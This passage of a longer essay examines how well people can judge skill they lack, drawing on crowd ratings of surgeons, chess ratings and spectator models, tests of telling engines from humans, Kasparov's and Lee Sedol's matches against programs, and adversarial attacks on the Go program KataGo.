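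There were nine comparisons, one for each pair of groups on each part of the operation. The difference in the volunteers' scores was statistically significant in only one, between the trainees and the most experienced surgeons. Olsen and colleagues also asked the volunteers whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them. They said yes 49 per cent of the time for the trainees and 52 per cent for the surgeons who did the operation regularly. Volunteers with a background in health care did no better than the rest.

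However, the two expert raters also had trouble with adjacent levels. Their scores separated the trainees from the most experienced group, but didn't reliably separate either from the group in between. With only five surgeons per group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences, so it is weak evidence that nobody can see them. The study provides better evidence that crowds don't always match experts, even when the range of skill includes beginners.

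Results from smaller studies are mixed. *Does Surgeon Experience Correlate with Crowd-Sourced Skill Assessment in Robotic Bariatric Surgery?* (2022) covered 14 surgeons and 154 stomach operations, and found that more experienced surgeons got higher scores. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed Does Not Correlate*, a study of trainees breaking up kidney stones with a laser, crowd scores didn't track experience. Crowds seem to rate surgeons most accurately when skill shows in how the surgeon's hands move. In a long cancer operation, more of the skill may lie in knowing where to cut and what to leave alone, which someone who doesn't know the anatomy can't see.

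### Checking the ratings against patients

Most of these studies treat the expert surgeons' ratings as correct. But surgeons might be judging style, and a crowd that agreed with them might only be noticing the same style, so the ratings need to be checked against patient outcomes. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known check of this kind. Twenty practising surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average ratings, which ran from 2.6 to 4.8, with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky the patients were to operate on.

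Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5 per cent had complications and 0.26 per cent died, compared with 5.2 per cent and 0.05 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated surgeons' patients also needed another operation about twice as often. So surgeons watching a single video could see differences among fully qualified colleagues, and those differences were associated with serious harm to patients. A patient could hardly have discovered this from one operation, since about 85 per cent of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients had no complications.

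The ratings don't measure how good a surgeon is in general, though. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* followed up the gastric bypass patients and found that patients of the top-rated and bottom-rated quarters of surgeons had lost about the same amount of excess weight after a year. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' ratings from bypass videos with their results in another stomach operation, sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7 per cent for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5 per cent for the bottom-rated. The top-rated surgeons also did more than twice as many obesity operations a year, so practice, or a more practised team, may explain some of the original difference in complications.

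Crowds agree with surgeons, and surgeons' ratings predict complications, but it doesn't follow that crowd ratings predict complications. That has to be tested directly. If crowd scores correlate with expert scores at 0.78, and expert scores correlate with patients' results at, say, 0.5, the correlation between crowd scores and results could still be zero, because the part of the experts' judgement that the crowd misses may be the part that predicts patients' results.

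*Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), a UroToday report of a conference presentation, describes how Ghani's group compared crowd ratings of 29 practising surgeons in the same Michigan programme with their patients' outcomes. Through C-SATS, 285 people rated videos of the step in which the surgeon sews the bladder back onto the urethra. Patients of the top quarter of surgeons needed a replacement catheter and returned to hospital less often than patients of the bottom quarter, but they were no less likely to lose too much blood. The catheter result is fairly persuasive, because a catheter protects the join that the crowd had watched the surgeon sew. By contrast, *Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement* (Goldenberg, Nabhani and colleagues, 2017) found that crowd scores didn't predict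 a later narrowing of the ureter after bladder removal, and that the surgeons who reviewed the videos couldn't predict it either.

The Michigan result is the best evidence that untrained people can see differences between qualified surgeons that matter to patients. But it compares the seven surgeons the crowd rated lowest with the eight rated highest, leaving out the 14 in the middle, so it doesn't show that the crowd could pick the safer of two similar surgeons.

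## Chess ratings and what a spectator can see

Every chess game produces a result, and the rating system uses those results to measure the gap in skill between any two players. This makes it fairly easy to compare the size of a gap with how much of it a spectator can see. A surgeon's results are harder to use this way, because they take years to collect and depend on the patients as well as the surgeon.

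### What a rating gap predicts

Elo ratings take their name from Arpad Elo, who devised the system. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. The formula gives 0.64 for a gap of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400. A player who wins 60 per cent of games against someone, with no draws, is about 70 points stronger.

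ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains that Elo based his formula on the assumption that every player has a "true strength" that nobody can measure directly, and that the strength a player shows varies around it from game to game. The weaker player wins when they have a good enough day and the stronger player has a bad enough one.

Chess ratings predict results well, though less well when the gap between the players' ratings is very large. Olson (2014), in *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings*, found that the higher-rated player's share of wins levels out at about 90 per cent. He suspects this is because some talented newcomers have ratings that haven't caught up with their skill. His extreme example is Awonder Liang, who beat a grandmaster in 2012 at the age of nine.

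Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master (one title below grandmaster), gives a rough guide to chess ratings. His *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024) puts adult beginners at about 600, masters at 2200 to 2400 and the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544. Magnus Carlsen holds the highest rating any person has reached, 2882.

The formula also shows that a beginner can learn little from their own results about how much stronger an opponent is. If the formula held over such large gaps, a beginner rated 800 would score one point in about 3,200 games against a master rated 2200 and one in about 160,000 against a champion rated 2882. A single game between the champion and the master would usually be enough to rank them, because the champion's expected score is 0.98.

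### How many games it takes

The closer two players are in rating, the more games it takes to show which one is stronger. If two players are 100 points apart and no games are drawn, the stronger one has a 95 per cent chance of winning a 33-game match. Nine games are enough at 200 points, and three at 400. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games, so players 50 points apart would need about 130.

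For a given expected score, draws make a skill gap easier to detect because results vary less from game to game. If half the games between players 100 points apart end in draws, about 20 games are enough to tell the players apart, but many club players will never play that many against the same opponent. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* found that tournament players overrated themselves by 89 points, a gap that would take about 40 decisive games to show.

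A spectator who only counts results needs to see many games to tell which of two closely matched players is better, but doesn't need to know anything about chess. Someone who can judge the moves might need fewer games, depending on how the difference in skill shows up on the board.

### Small edges and single blunders

A pseudonymous writer on an internet forum contrasts two simplified pictures of chess. In one, players win by repeatedly finding slightly better moves. In the other, most moves make no difference, and a player loses by making one bad mistake.

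Suppose a chess game consists of 30 small contests. The player who finds the better move wins each contest, and the player who wins more contests wins the game. To score an average of 0.76 per game, as expected at a gap of 200 Elo points, the stronger player needs to win only 56 or 57 per cent of the contests. This small edge adds up over 30 contests, while good and bad luck partly cancel out. A spectator who sees one contest and picks its winner as the stronger player will be right only slightly more often than by tossing a coin, even if they can judge the moves perfectly. To be right 95 per cent of the time, they would need to see about 160 contests, or a little over five games.

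Suppose two players differ only in how often they blunder. The stronger blunders on 1 per cent of moves and the weaker on 3 per cent, and the first blunder loses. The weaker player blunders first in about three-quarters of the games that contain a blunder. In about 30 per cent of games, neither player blunders in the first 30 moves, so even an expert spectator would see no difference between them in those moves. Because all the evidence is in a few moves, a spectator can learn a lot from a game by recognizing the blunders, but will learn nothing from it otherwise.

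Real chess fits both pictures to some extent. The forum writer has the impression that a player's worst move explains results better than the average quality of their moves. If that is right, it would favour the second picture.

### An experiment nobody has to be a champion to run

The same writer proposes an experiment to find out how far above their own level people can tell two advisers apart. The writer says they aren't particularly motivated to carry it out.

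A chess player would first play many games with help from an engine (a chess-playing program) about as strong as they are, to establish a joint rating for the pair, then repeat this with a series of stronger engines. Next, they would get advice from two engines at once without knowing which was better. In one version, they would see only each engine's preferred moves and scores. In another, they would also see the continuations each engine expects. In a third, they could use the engines however they liked, even playing them against each other while their own clock ran.

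The player's rating with both advisers should fall between their ratings with each one alone. If the player can tell which adviser is better, the rating should be close to the higher of the two. If the player can't tell, it should be about halfway between them when small edges decide games, and lower when blunders do. For example, if one adviser blunders on 1 per cent of moves and the other on 3 per cent, a player who follows each half the time will blunder on 2 per cent. Under the first-blunder rule, that is about 120 Elo points worse than always following the better adviser and 70 points better than always following the worse one.

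The experiment would mainly test whether the advisers' distance in skill from the player matters as much as the gap between the two advisers. The player might find it easier to tell 1800 from 2100 than 2700 from 3300, although the second gap is twice as big. There might also be a level above which the player is always guessing. The player might even prefer the weaker adviser because it agrees with them more often, just as a judge who grades tests against their own answers sometimes prefers the weaker one.

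Some of the results would be hard to interpret because weak engines tend to make mistakes that people wouldn't, strong players draw more often, and ratings above the human range are difficult to calibrate.

### How many errors a spectator notices

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a skill gap that decides nearly every game can be almost invisible to a spectator.

A game consists of 30 decisions, ten each of difficulty 0, 2 and 4. A player of skill *s* makes an error on a decision of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*s* − *b*)), and an observer of skill *o* notices that error with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *o*)). Each probability is 50 per cent when the person's skill equals the decision's difficulty.

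A player of skill 4 makes about 6.4 errors per game, and a player of skill 6 makes about 1.4. The table shows the average number of these errors that different observers notice. The last column shows roughly how many games they must watch to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing more errors by the weaker player.

| Observer's skill | Errors noticed, player of skill 4 | Errors noticed, player of skill 6 | Games needed |
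|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Notices every error | 6.37 | 1.40 | 1 |

An observer of skill 0 must watch about eight times as many games as an observer of skill 4 to tell the two players apart. In about two games out of three, the skill-0 observer sees no errors by either player. This observer also underestimates the gap between the players, noticing a difference of about 0.27 errors per game when the real difference is almost 5.

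The stronger player makes fewer errors in about 98 per cent of games. If the player who makes fewer errors always wins, that corresponds to a gap of around 700 Elo points. A novice who looks up the result of one game will judge which player is stronger more reliably than a novice who watches 16 games without learning who won.

Real spectators often mistake good moves for errors, which the observers so far never do. These false alarms hurt the weaker observer much more. If the observer of skill 0 also wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound moves, the number of games needed rises from 16 to about 140. At 5 per cent, the two players appear to make almost exactly the same number of errors, about 1.5 per game each. Above about 5.4 per cent, the stronger player appears to make more errors, because the stronger player makes more good moves for the observer to misjudge, and watching more games only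 makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. For the observer of skill 4, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent only reduces the apparent difference from 2.9 errors per game to 2.7.

The model leaves out the consequences of errors, so it probably understates what spectators can see. Someone who misses a mistake may still notice three moves later that the player has lost a queen. But the model also assumes that spectators are equally likely to object to any sound move, which may overstate their ability to tell players apart. The stronger player makes more good moves, and because the best moves often look the strangest, spectators would also wrongly object to a larger share of them.

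### Guessing ratings from games

Guessing players' ratings from their games is a popular pastime. In hieuimba's online quiz *Guess The Elo*, people look at one game from the chess website Lichess and choose its rating from four options. The ratings range from 200 to 3000, so some choices must be much easier than others, and a good score wouldn't show that people can tell adjacent levels apart.

*Guess the Elo*, a student project by Soergel, Chnaras and Song, used the chess engine Stockfish to score tournament players' moves in games from a collection of a million. According to the team's project page, *Guess the elo (chess)*, the scores correlated only weakly with a player's rating when taken from a single game, but more strongly when averaged over several games. If the errors in different games were independent, averaging ten games would raise a correlation of, say, 0.3 to about 0.7.

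In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), a program sorted players into seven skill groups using the first eight moves by each side in a game. It chose the correct group up to 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing if the groups are equally common. Early moves are a hard test, because weak players can memorize the same openings as strong ones. But the two results suggest that someone who guesses a rating badly from one game may not have overlooked much, because much of the difference in skill doesn't appear in that game.

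Some spectators misread what they see. *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, a blog post on Chess.com, describes an informal experiment in which one participant lost his queen on move 17 and resigned against a player with more than twice his rating. He decided that his opponent was a robot rated 1500, because he thought no human would have seen one of its rook moves in five seconds. The organizer thought it was the most natural move in the position, since it put the rook on the only open file, and doubted that a 1500 could have won so cleanly. The participant's mistakes are an odd combination, because he took an ordinary good move for a superhuman one but gave the opponent who played it a fairly modest rating. This is one person's guess in one game, so it shows only that such mistakes happen.

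A move's strength only partly explains whether it impresses spectators. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) modelled which moves Lichess users call brilliant. The structure of the possible continuations helped predict this even after accounting for the move's strength. If a weak engine and a strong engine both rated a move highly, the model predicted that users would find it less brilliant. So people seem to admire good moves that look bad at first. A player whose strong moves look obvious may get less credit, though experts' tastes may differ from those of the anonymous users in the study.

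### Telling Maia from people

Researchers have measured more carefully whether chess players can recognize a program. Most chess engines look for the best move, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) defines Maia's task as predicting the move that a person of a given rating played in a given position. Maia has nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), it matches more than half of human moves, in a game with over 30 legal moves per turn on average. It also has a human-like preference for captures and checks over quieter moves.

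In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 chess players with an average rating of 1564 each play eight games of blitz, with five minutes per side. Each participant played twice against four opponents: a person rated 1136, the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100, Stockfish on a low setting, and Stockfish at full strength. The experimenter made each opponent's moves after about ten seconds, so participants couldn't identify an engine by its speed. Games began at move 10 from roughly equal positions, so they couldn't rely on odd openings either. After each game, participants judged whether their opponent was a human or an engine.

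*Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (Koerts, 2024), a thesis on the same experiment, also reports the average strength rating participants gave each opponent, from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong), and the points they scored.

| Opponent | Judged human, out of 48 games | Perceived strength | Participants' points, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 3.73 | 36 |
| Maia | 33 | 3.79 | 32.5 |
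| Stockfish, low setting | 18 | 4.52 | 13.5 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 6.25 | 1 |

Maia passed for human almost as often as the human did, despite losing most of its games. Stockfish at full strength, by far the best player of the four, passed least often. Passing therefore had little to do with playing well. Eisma and colleagues conclude that a program this strong passes only by playing suboptimal moves that resemble people's.

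The participants were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60 per cent. They would have been right in 75 per cent if they had called every opponent an engine, although they had no way of knowing that three-quarters of the games were against engines. Their confidence averaged about 5 out of 7 against each of the four opponents, including Maia, an engine they mistook for a human about two-thirds of the time.

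People drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some took simple mistakes as a sign of a human, others as a sign of an engine on a low setting. This also happened in the Chess.com experiment, where the participants played Maia and each other. One player thought an opponent who allowed checkmate in one move must be human, because even a weak bot would try to survive longer. Another saw a good tactic followed by an easy checkmate and correctly concluded that the opponent was a bot. Participants in *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?* guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time, but there were only five of them, and even a player rated 2100 guessed wrong.

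The best clues in that experiment came from resignation and timing rather than from the moves. One participant noticed that Maia hadn't resigned, and another noticed that it didn't speed up when it was short of time, partly because the organizer relayed its moves slowly. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a newer program that may remove both clues because it also imitates how long people think and when they resign.

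The Dutch experiment's ratings of perceived strength are more relevant to judging skill. Participants could tell that full-strength Stockfish was better than the weakened version, even though both beat most of them, which is evidence against a strict version of the ranking claim. But they were playing, not just watching, and losing quickly is a strong hint that the opponent is better. The gap between the two versions was also enormous, so the result doesn't show whether participants could have ranked two strong engines.

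Better players saw larger differences in strength between the opponents. The higher a participant's own rating, the weaker they thought the human and Maia were (correlations of −0.43 and −0.54). They also tended to think full-strength Stockfish was stronger, though with only 24 participants that correlation (0.35) could be chance. Both the error model and the marking model predict this pattern, but it doesn't confirm either one, because better players also beat the weak opponents more easily and may have judged them by the score. Better players were, if anything, more likely to mistake Maia for a human. Eisma and colleagues suggest that these players recognized human-looking moves but didn't realize an engine could play them.

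The mix of opponents makes the human-or-engine answers hard to interpret. The human and Maia were much weaker than the typical participant, and both versions of Stockfish were stronger. A participant who guessed "engine" after every loss and "human" otherwise would have produced much the same results.

Even the scores were an imperfect measure of skill. An opponent that takes ten seconds per move uses five minutes in 30 moves, so a participant could win on time from a hopeless position. A score of one point in 48 games against full-strength Stockfish would imply that it was about 670 Elo points stronger than the participants, but its estimated rating was about 2,000 points above theirs.

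### A stronger engine as judge

A judge who is stronger than the players can learn much more from their moves. Regan began developing his method for this after a cheating accusation at the 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) describes trying to reproduce the accusation and finding that counting how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move isn't enough.

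Engines change their preferred move as they search deeper, so a suspicious analyst can find more "matches" by accepting a match at any depth. Easy positions also produce more matches. If every move but one loses the game, a strong player will usually find the right one without help. A player whose games contain many such positions will often agree with the engine, which is weak evidence of skill or cheating. Regan's principle is that the further the best move is ahead of the alternatives, the more likely a strong player is to find it.

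His model makes this precise. An engine first assigns a value to every reasonable move in a position, measured in pawns. If a move is worth δ less than the best move, then in one version of the model the probability of choosing it is

*p* = *p*₁ · exp(−(δ/*s*)^*c*),

where *p*₁ is the probability of choosing the best move. The two parameters *s* and *c* describe the player. A lower *s*, which Regan calls sensitivity, means that the player is better at noticing small advantages. A higher *c*, or consistency, means that the player is better at avoiding large mistakes. They roughly correspond to the two pictures of chess, with small edges in one and blunders in the other.

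Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, the second 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third 1 pawn worse. Take two players with illustrative values of *s* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, and let *c* = 0.5 for both. The first player chooses the best move about 71 per cent of the time, the second-best 26 per cent and the third 3 per cent. For the second player, the figures are 62, 31 and 7 per cent. A single move hardly distinguishes the two players, since both will probably choose the best one, but over hundreds of positions the difference between 3 and 7 per cent becomes clear.

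To rate a player, Regan works backward from the moves the player chose to the parameters that best fit them. He has also worked out how the parameters correspond to Elo ratings, so he can estimate the player's rating from the moves alone. The model's only information about chess is the engine's values and how they change as the engine searches deeper. It doesn't even include where the pieces are.

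This is a very thorough form of downward discrimination, because the engine is hundreds of points stronger than any human player and can measure differences that spectators miss. The method shows that strong players' moves contain evidence of who is better, much of which spectators can't recognize. But it requires a judge stronger than the players. The strongest engines available have no such judge, so the safest way to rank them is to have them play each other.

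### Taking a program for an expert, and missing its progress

The history of computer chess gives an idea of how long a program can be better than most people and still worse than experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. The estimate runs from 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the top human rating was 2851.

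The end date, 2006, is better supported than the start date. AI Impacts took the early rating from a chart that gives no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end date still depends on which test is used. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it would have had the higher rating. The 2006 figure comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

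If progress had been steady, which is a simplification, programs would have gained about 43 points a year and reached 1500 in about 1973. A program with that rating would score 98 per cent against a beginner rated 800 and 2 per cent against a master rated 2200. The beginner would lose almost every game and might well conclude that the program plays like an expert, because all players far enough above 800 look much the same to a beginner. At 43 points a year, programs would need another 17 years to match the master and 33 to surpass the world's best player.

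The same beginner would later make the opposite error and notice no improvement. Between 1973 and 2006, the program gains 1,400 points, but the beginner was already losing nearly every game, so their score against it falls only from about 2 per cent to almost nothing. People who rely on such games might say that progress had stopped while the program was passing club players, then masters, then grandmasters.

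Chess programs kept improving after 2006, when even the best human players could no longer measure that progress well by playing against them. By July 2020, the top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558, which was 656 points above Rybka's in 2006. According to the Elo formula, the 2020 program should score about 98 points out of 100 against the 2006 Rybka.

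## Deep Blue and AlphaGo: what champions misread by watching

Beginners misjudge strong players because they don't understand most of what strong players do. World champions rarely have that problem with other people, but two misjudged programs. Garry Kasparov lost a chess match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and Lee Sedol lost a match at the board game Go to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Both had good reason to expect to win. They could judge single moves far better than almost anyone watching, and their mistakes were mainly in what they concluded about the rest of the program's play.

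### Forecasts based on last year's machine

Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Before the rematch in New York, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat reported in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). Schaeffer had predicted 4–2 himself, he admitted in a report for the University of Alberta (1997). Even Murray Campbell, who helped build the machine, thought a drawn match most likely, he recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. Kasparov lost 3½–2½, his first defeat in a match.

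The experts were mostly judging an earlier version of Deep Blue. IBM had since roughly doubled the machine's speed, to between 100 and 200 million positions a second, and had added to the chess patterns its chips could recognize. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had been working full-time on its play. Outsiders knew little of this, although a smaller version had toured the country playing exhibition games. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Kasparov refused to believe the machine could play much better than the programs sold in shops.

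The first game seemed to prove Kasparov right. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, reached the kind of position that computers handled badly, and won. The Independent's *Chess* column later recalled that the programmers had seemed not to have fixed the previous year's basic defects. After Deep Blue won the second game, the same column asked what the machine had been doing in the first. Spectators had nearly reversed their opinion in a day, on the evidence of two games.

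### The odd rook move

At the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing but could have prolonged the game by giving check with a rook. It moved the rook to a useless square instead, and the game was over a move later. The radio producer Stephanie Foo reports in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that Campbell told her a bug had made the program abandon its calculation at the last second and play a random move.

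Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He thought that if Kasparov came to believe the machine saw further than he did, this might explain why he resigned game 2 in a position he could have drawn. The statistician Nate Silver made the story famous in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Silver claims, in a line quoted by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, that Kasparov concluded "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence".

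The evidence for the bug is good. In an online discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first dismissed the story as nonsense. He accepted that the bug was real after another participant quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by the machine's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, published ten years before Silver's. According to the quoted passages, the same bug had made the smaller machine throw away a pawn in a training match. It had to do with how the program handled its time, and a member of the team fixed it the night after game 1.

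The evidence that Kasparov took the move for deep thinking is much weaker. Campbell said he didn't know whether his theory was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard asked him about it and told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. A denial 17 years later doesn't settle the matter, but his camp's accounts of the match also fit the theory badly. In *A new era*, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich describe the machine's play in game 1 as just what they were used to from computers, good at tactics and blind to long-term weaknesses. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that May that his anti-computer strategy had "worked perfectly in Game 1".

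In his 1997 notes, grandmaster John Nunn refers readers to Frederic Friedel's analysis of the rook check that Deep Blue didn't play (reprinted in Friedel, 2014, *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*). Friedel was a member of Kasparov's team, so the team probably studied the decision, and it may have impressed them. The claim that it caused Kasparov to lose game 2 is conjecture.

The story has become neater in retelling than the evidence supports. Klint Finley, in a 2012 article about Silver's book, places the odd move at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, "depending on who's telling the story". He quotes grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined defensive move by a player who was ahead. Deep Blue was losing at the end of game 1, so Seirawan was almost certainly talking about game 2.

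### Game 2 and the suspicion of human help

In game 2, Deep Blue slowly squeezed Kasparov's pieces onto the back rows. Late in the game it could have sent its queen after some pawns, the kind of move most people expected from a computer. Instead it played a quiet bishop move that removed Kasparov's last chance to make his pieces active. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, reports that the game shocked even the machine's developers. He thought chess masters who weren't told who was playing would guess that a grandmaster had beaten a computer.

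Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich list what bothered his camp that night: the machine's style had changed completely since the day before, and after taking three or four minutes over every move, it had suddenly taken fifteen. When someone asked Kasparov about intervention after game 3, he compared the game to the goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand against England in 1986. The news agency Hina reported that by August he was calling the match a scam and naming four grandmasters who he said had interfered.

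According to Chabris, the official appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. Albert Silver (2014) writes in *Komodo 8* that IBM published the complete computer logs in 2000. Kasparov eventually agreed, writing that after twenty years of analysis his answer to whether Deep Blue cheated "is now 'no'" (quoted in Schaeffer, 2017, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*).

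The log that Hyatt posted contains a simple explanation for the bishop move. When Deep Blue searched up to ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), it rated the queen move best, at about half a pawn in its favour. At eleven half-moves, the queen move's value fell from 0.55 pawns to 0.32, and the bishop move scored 0.37. A slightly deeper calculation produced what looked like a human sense of danger. In the log, the bishop move also took only a little over three minutes. Schaeffer and Plaat say it took fifteen, while Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say the long wait came two moves earlier, so even people who followed the match closely disagree about one of the main grounds for suspicion.

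Deep Blue then made a serious mistake. Its last move let Kasparov force a draw by repeatedly checking its king, although the program still evaluated its position as 1.6 pawns ahead. Kasparov resigned without seeing the draw, and a fan following on the internet first pointed it out. In 2014, Albert Silver gave the position to the engine Komodo 8 on an ordinary computer, and within seconds it found that most of Deep Blue's advantage had gone.

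Kasparov couldn't understand how Deep Blue could find the bishop move but miss what he called an easy draw. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a person, who might have miscalculated, but that he assumed the computer had calculated correctly.

This would have been a sensible way to reason about a person. Someone who plays positions as well as Deep Blue played that one is usually good at calculating too, so one brilliant move is evidence about the next, though not proof, since Kasparov missed the same draw. Deep Blue's strength depended much more on how far ahead the consequences of a move lay. It could calculate the consequences of the bishop move, but the draw was a few half-moves too deep. Kasparov judged the bishop move correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He had underestimated Deep Blue in his preparation, and by the time he resigned he was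 overestimating it.

The match result was also weaker evidence of Deep Blue's strength than the headlines suggested. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to take his chances. Only three of the six games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of them. If two players are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games.

### Lee Sedol's forecast

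In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. DeepMind announced this in January 2016, along with a match in March against Lee Sedol, who had been one of the world's best players for more than a decade. Based on the October games, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

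Lee may have underrated the program that beat Fan, or he may have judged it correctly and underrated how much it would improve in five months. Elo ratings that DeepMind published later help to separate these explanations. The October version was rated 3,144 and the March version 3,739, while an independent list of professionals had Lee at around 3,500. Based on those ratings, Lee would have scored about 4.4 points out of 5 against the October version, and his forecast would have come true about nine times in ten. Against the March version he could expect one point, which is what he got.

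The figures are rough, because the two lists use different methods. DeepMind also used the result of Lee's match to calibrate its scale, so the figures' agreement with the 4–1 score doesn't independently confirm them. But the figures suggest that Lee read the October games fairly well, and that most of his error came from misjudging how much AlphaGo would improve in the next five months.

Lee knew that DeepMind was still updating the program, but he said in February that four or five months of updates would not be enough. That would have been a safe assumption about a person, since no established professional gains 600 points in that time. Chess programs improved by a long-run average of about 43 points a year, and at that rate would have needed 14 years to gain as much. Studying the October games harder wouldn't have helped Lee much, because although one version's games can show how good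 it is, they don't show how fast the program is improving.

The 5–0 score was weak evidence even of how good the program was. A player with an 80 per cent chance of beating Fan in each game would win all five about one time in three, while a player of Lee's strength, with about a 97 per cent chance, would do so six times in seven. Fan's two wins in the informal games were better evidence that the October program had limits, although those games were faster.

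### Move 37

The most famous move of the match came early in game 2, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals often play this kind of move, called a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line. Playing it on the fifth lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth, which players had long regarded as too generous.

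Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board, took it off to check, and put it back. He was surprised and said he couldn't tell yet whether the move was good or bad. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Fan, a referee at the match, found it strange at first but came to think it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind later reported that the part of AlphaGo trained to predict human moves had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play this one.

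AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to see how the stone worked with others across the board. Redmond's first reaction still seems right. An odd move by a strong program may be a discovery, like this one, or a fault, like Deep Blue's rook move, and its oddness doesn't show which. In game 4, Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of AlphaGo's territory, and the program answered with a mistake and then a run of strange moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79 but that the program's estimate of its chances didn't drop until about move 87. The strange moves really were bad, and Lee won.

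### Why safe moves looked weak

Spectators also underrated some of AlphaGo's moves late in games it was winning, because the moves seemed to give points away. The program was built to maximize its probability of winning, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 20.

Suppose one move has a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and otherwise loses, while another has a 95% chance of winning by half a point. AlphaGo would choose the second. A professional counting territory sees a 20-point lead shrink to almost nothing and may well mistake this for careless play. Human players also simplify when they are ahead, but they can't calculate the rest of the game exactly, so they like to keep some spare points in case they have miscounted.

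The margin of victory is useful evidence of skill when people play each other, because a stronger player usually keeps taking points. It is much less useful for a program like AlphaGo, which isn't designed to maximize its points. All five of AlphaGo's games against Lee ended in resignation, so they had no final margin. In May 2017, a later version won one game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. The two were almost equal on score, but AlphaGo won all three of their games, and DeepMind rated that version more than 1,000 Elo points above the one that had beaten Lee.

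The same habit may have led some people to underrate the program that beat Fan. Once a program is comfortably ahead of a weaker opponent, it can win without showing how well it can play.

### A weakness that the results had missed

Results can be misleading, just as watching can mislead even champions. KataGo is a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human player. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program eventually won more than nine games in ten against KataGo at settings where KataGo was clearly superhuman.

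Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program. Its best method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. A competent human player would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win nearly every game he played against KataGo.

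KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each one, usually with a variation of the same trick.

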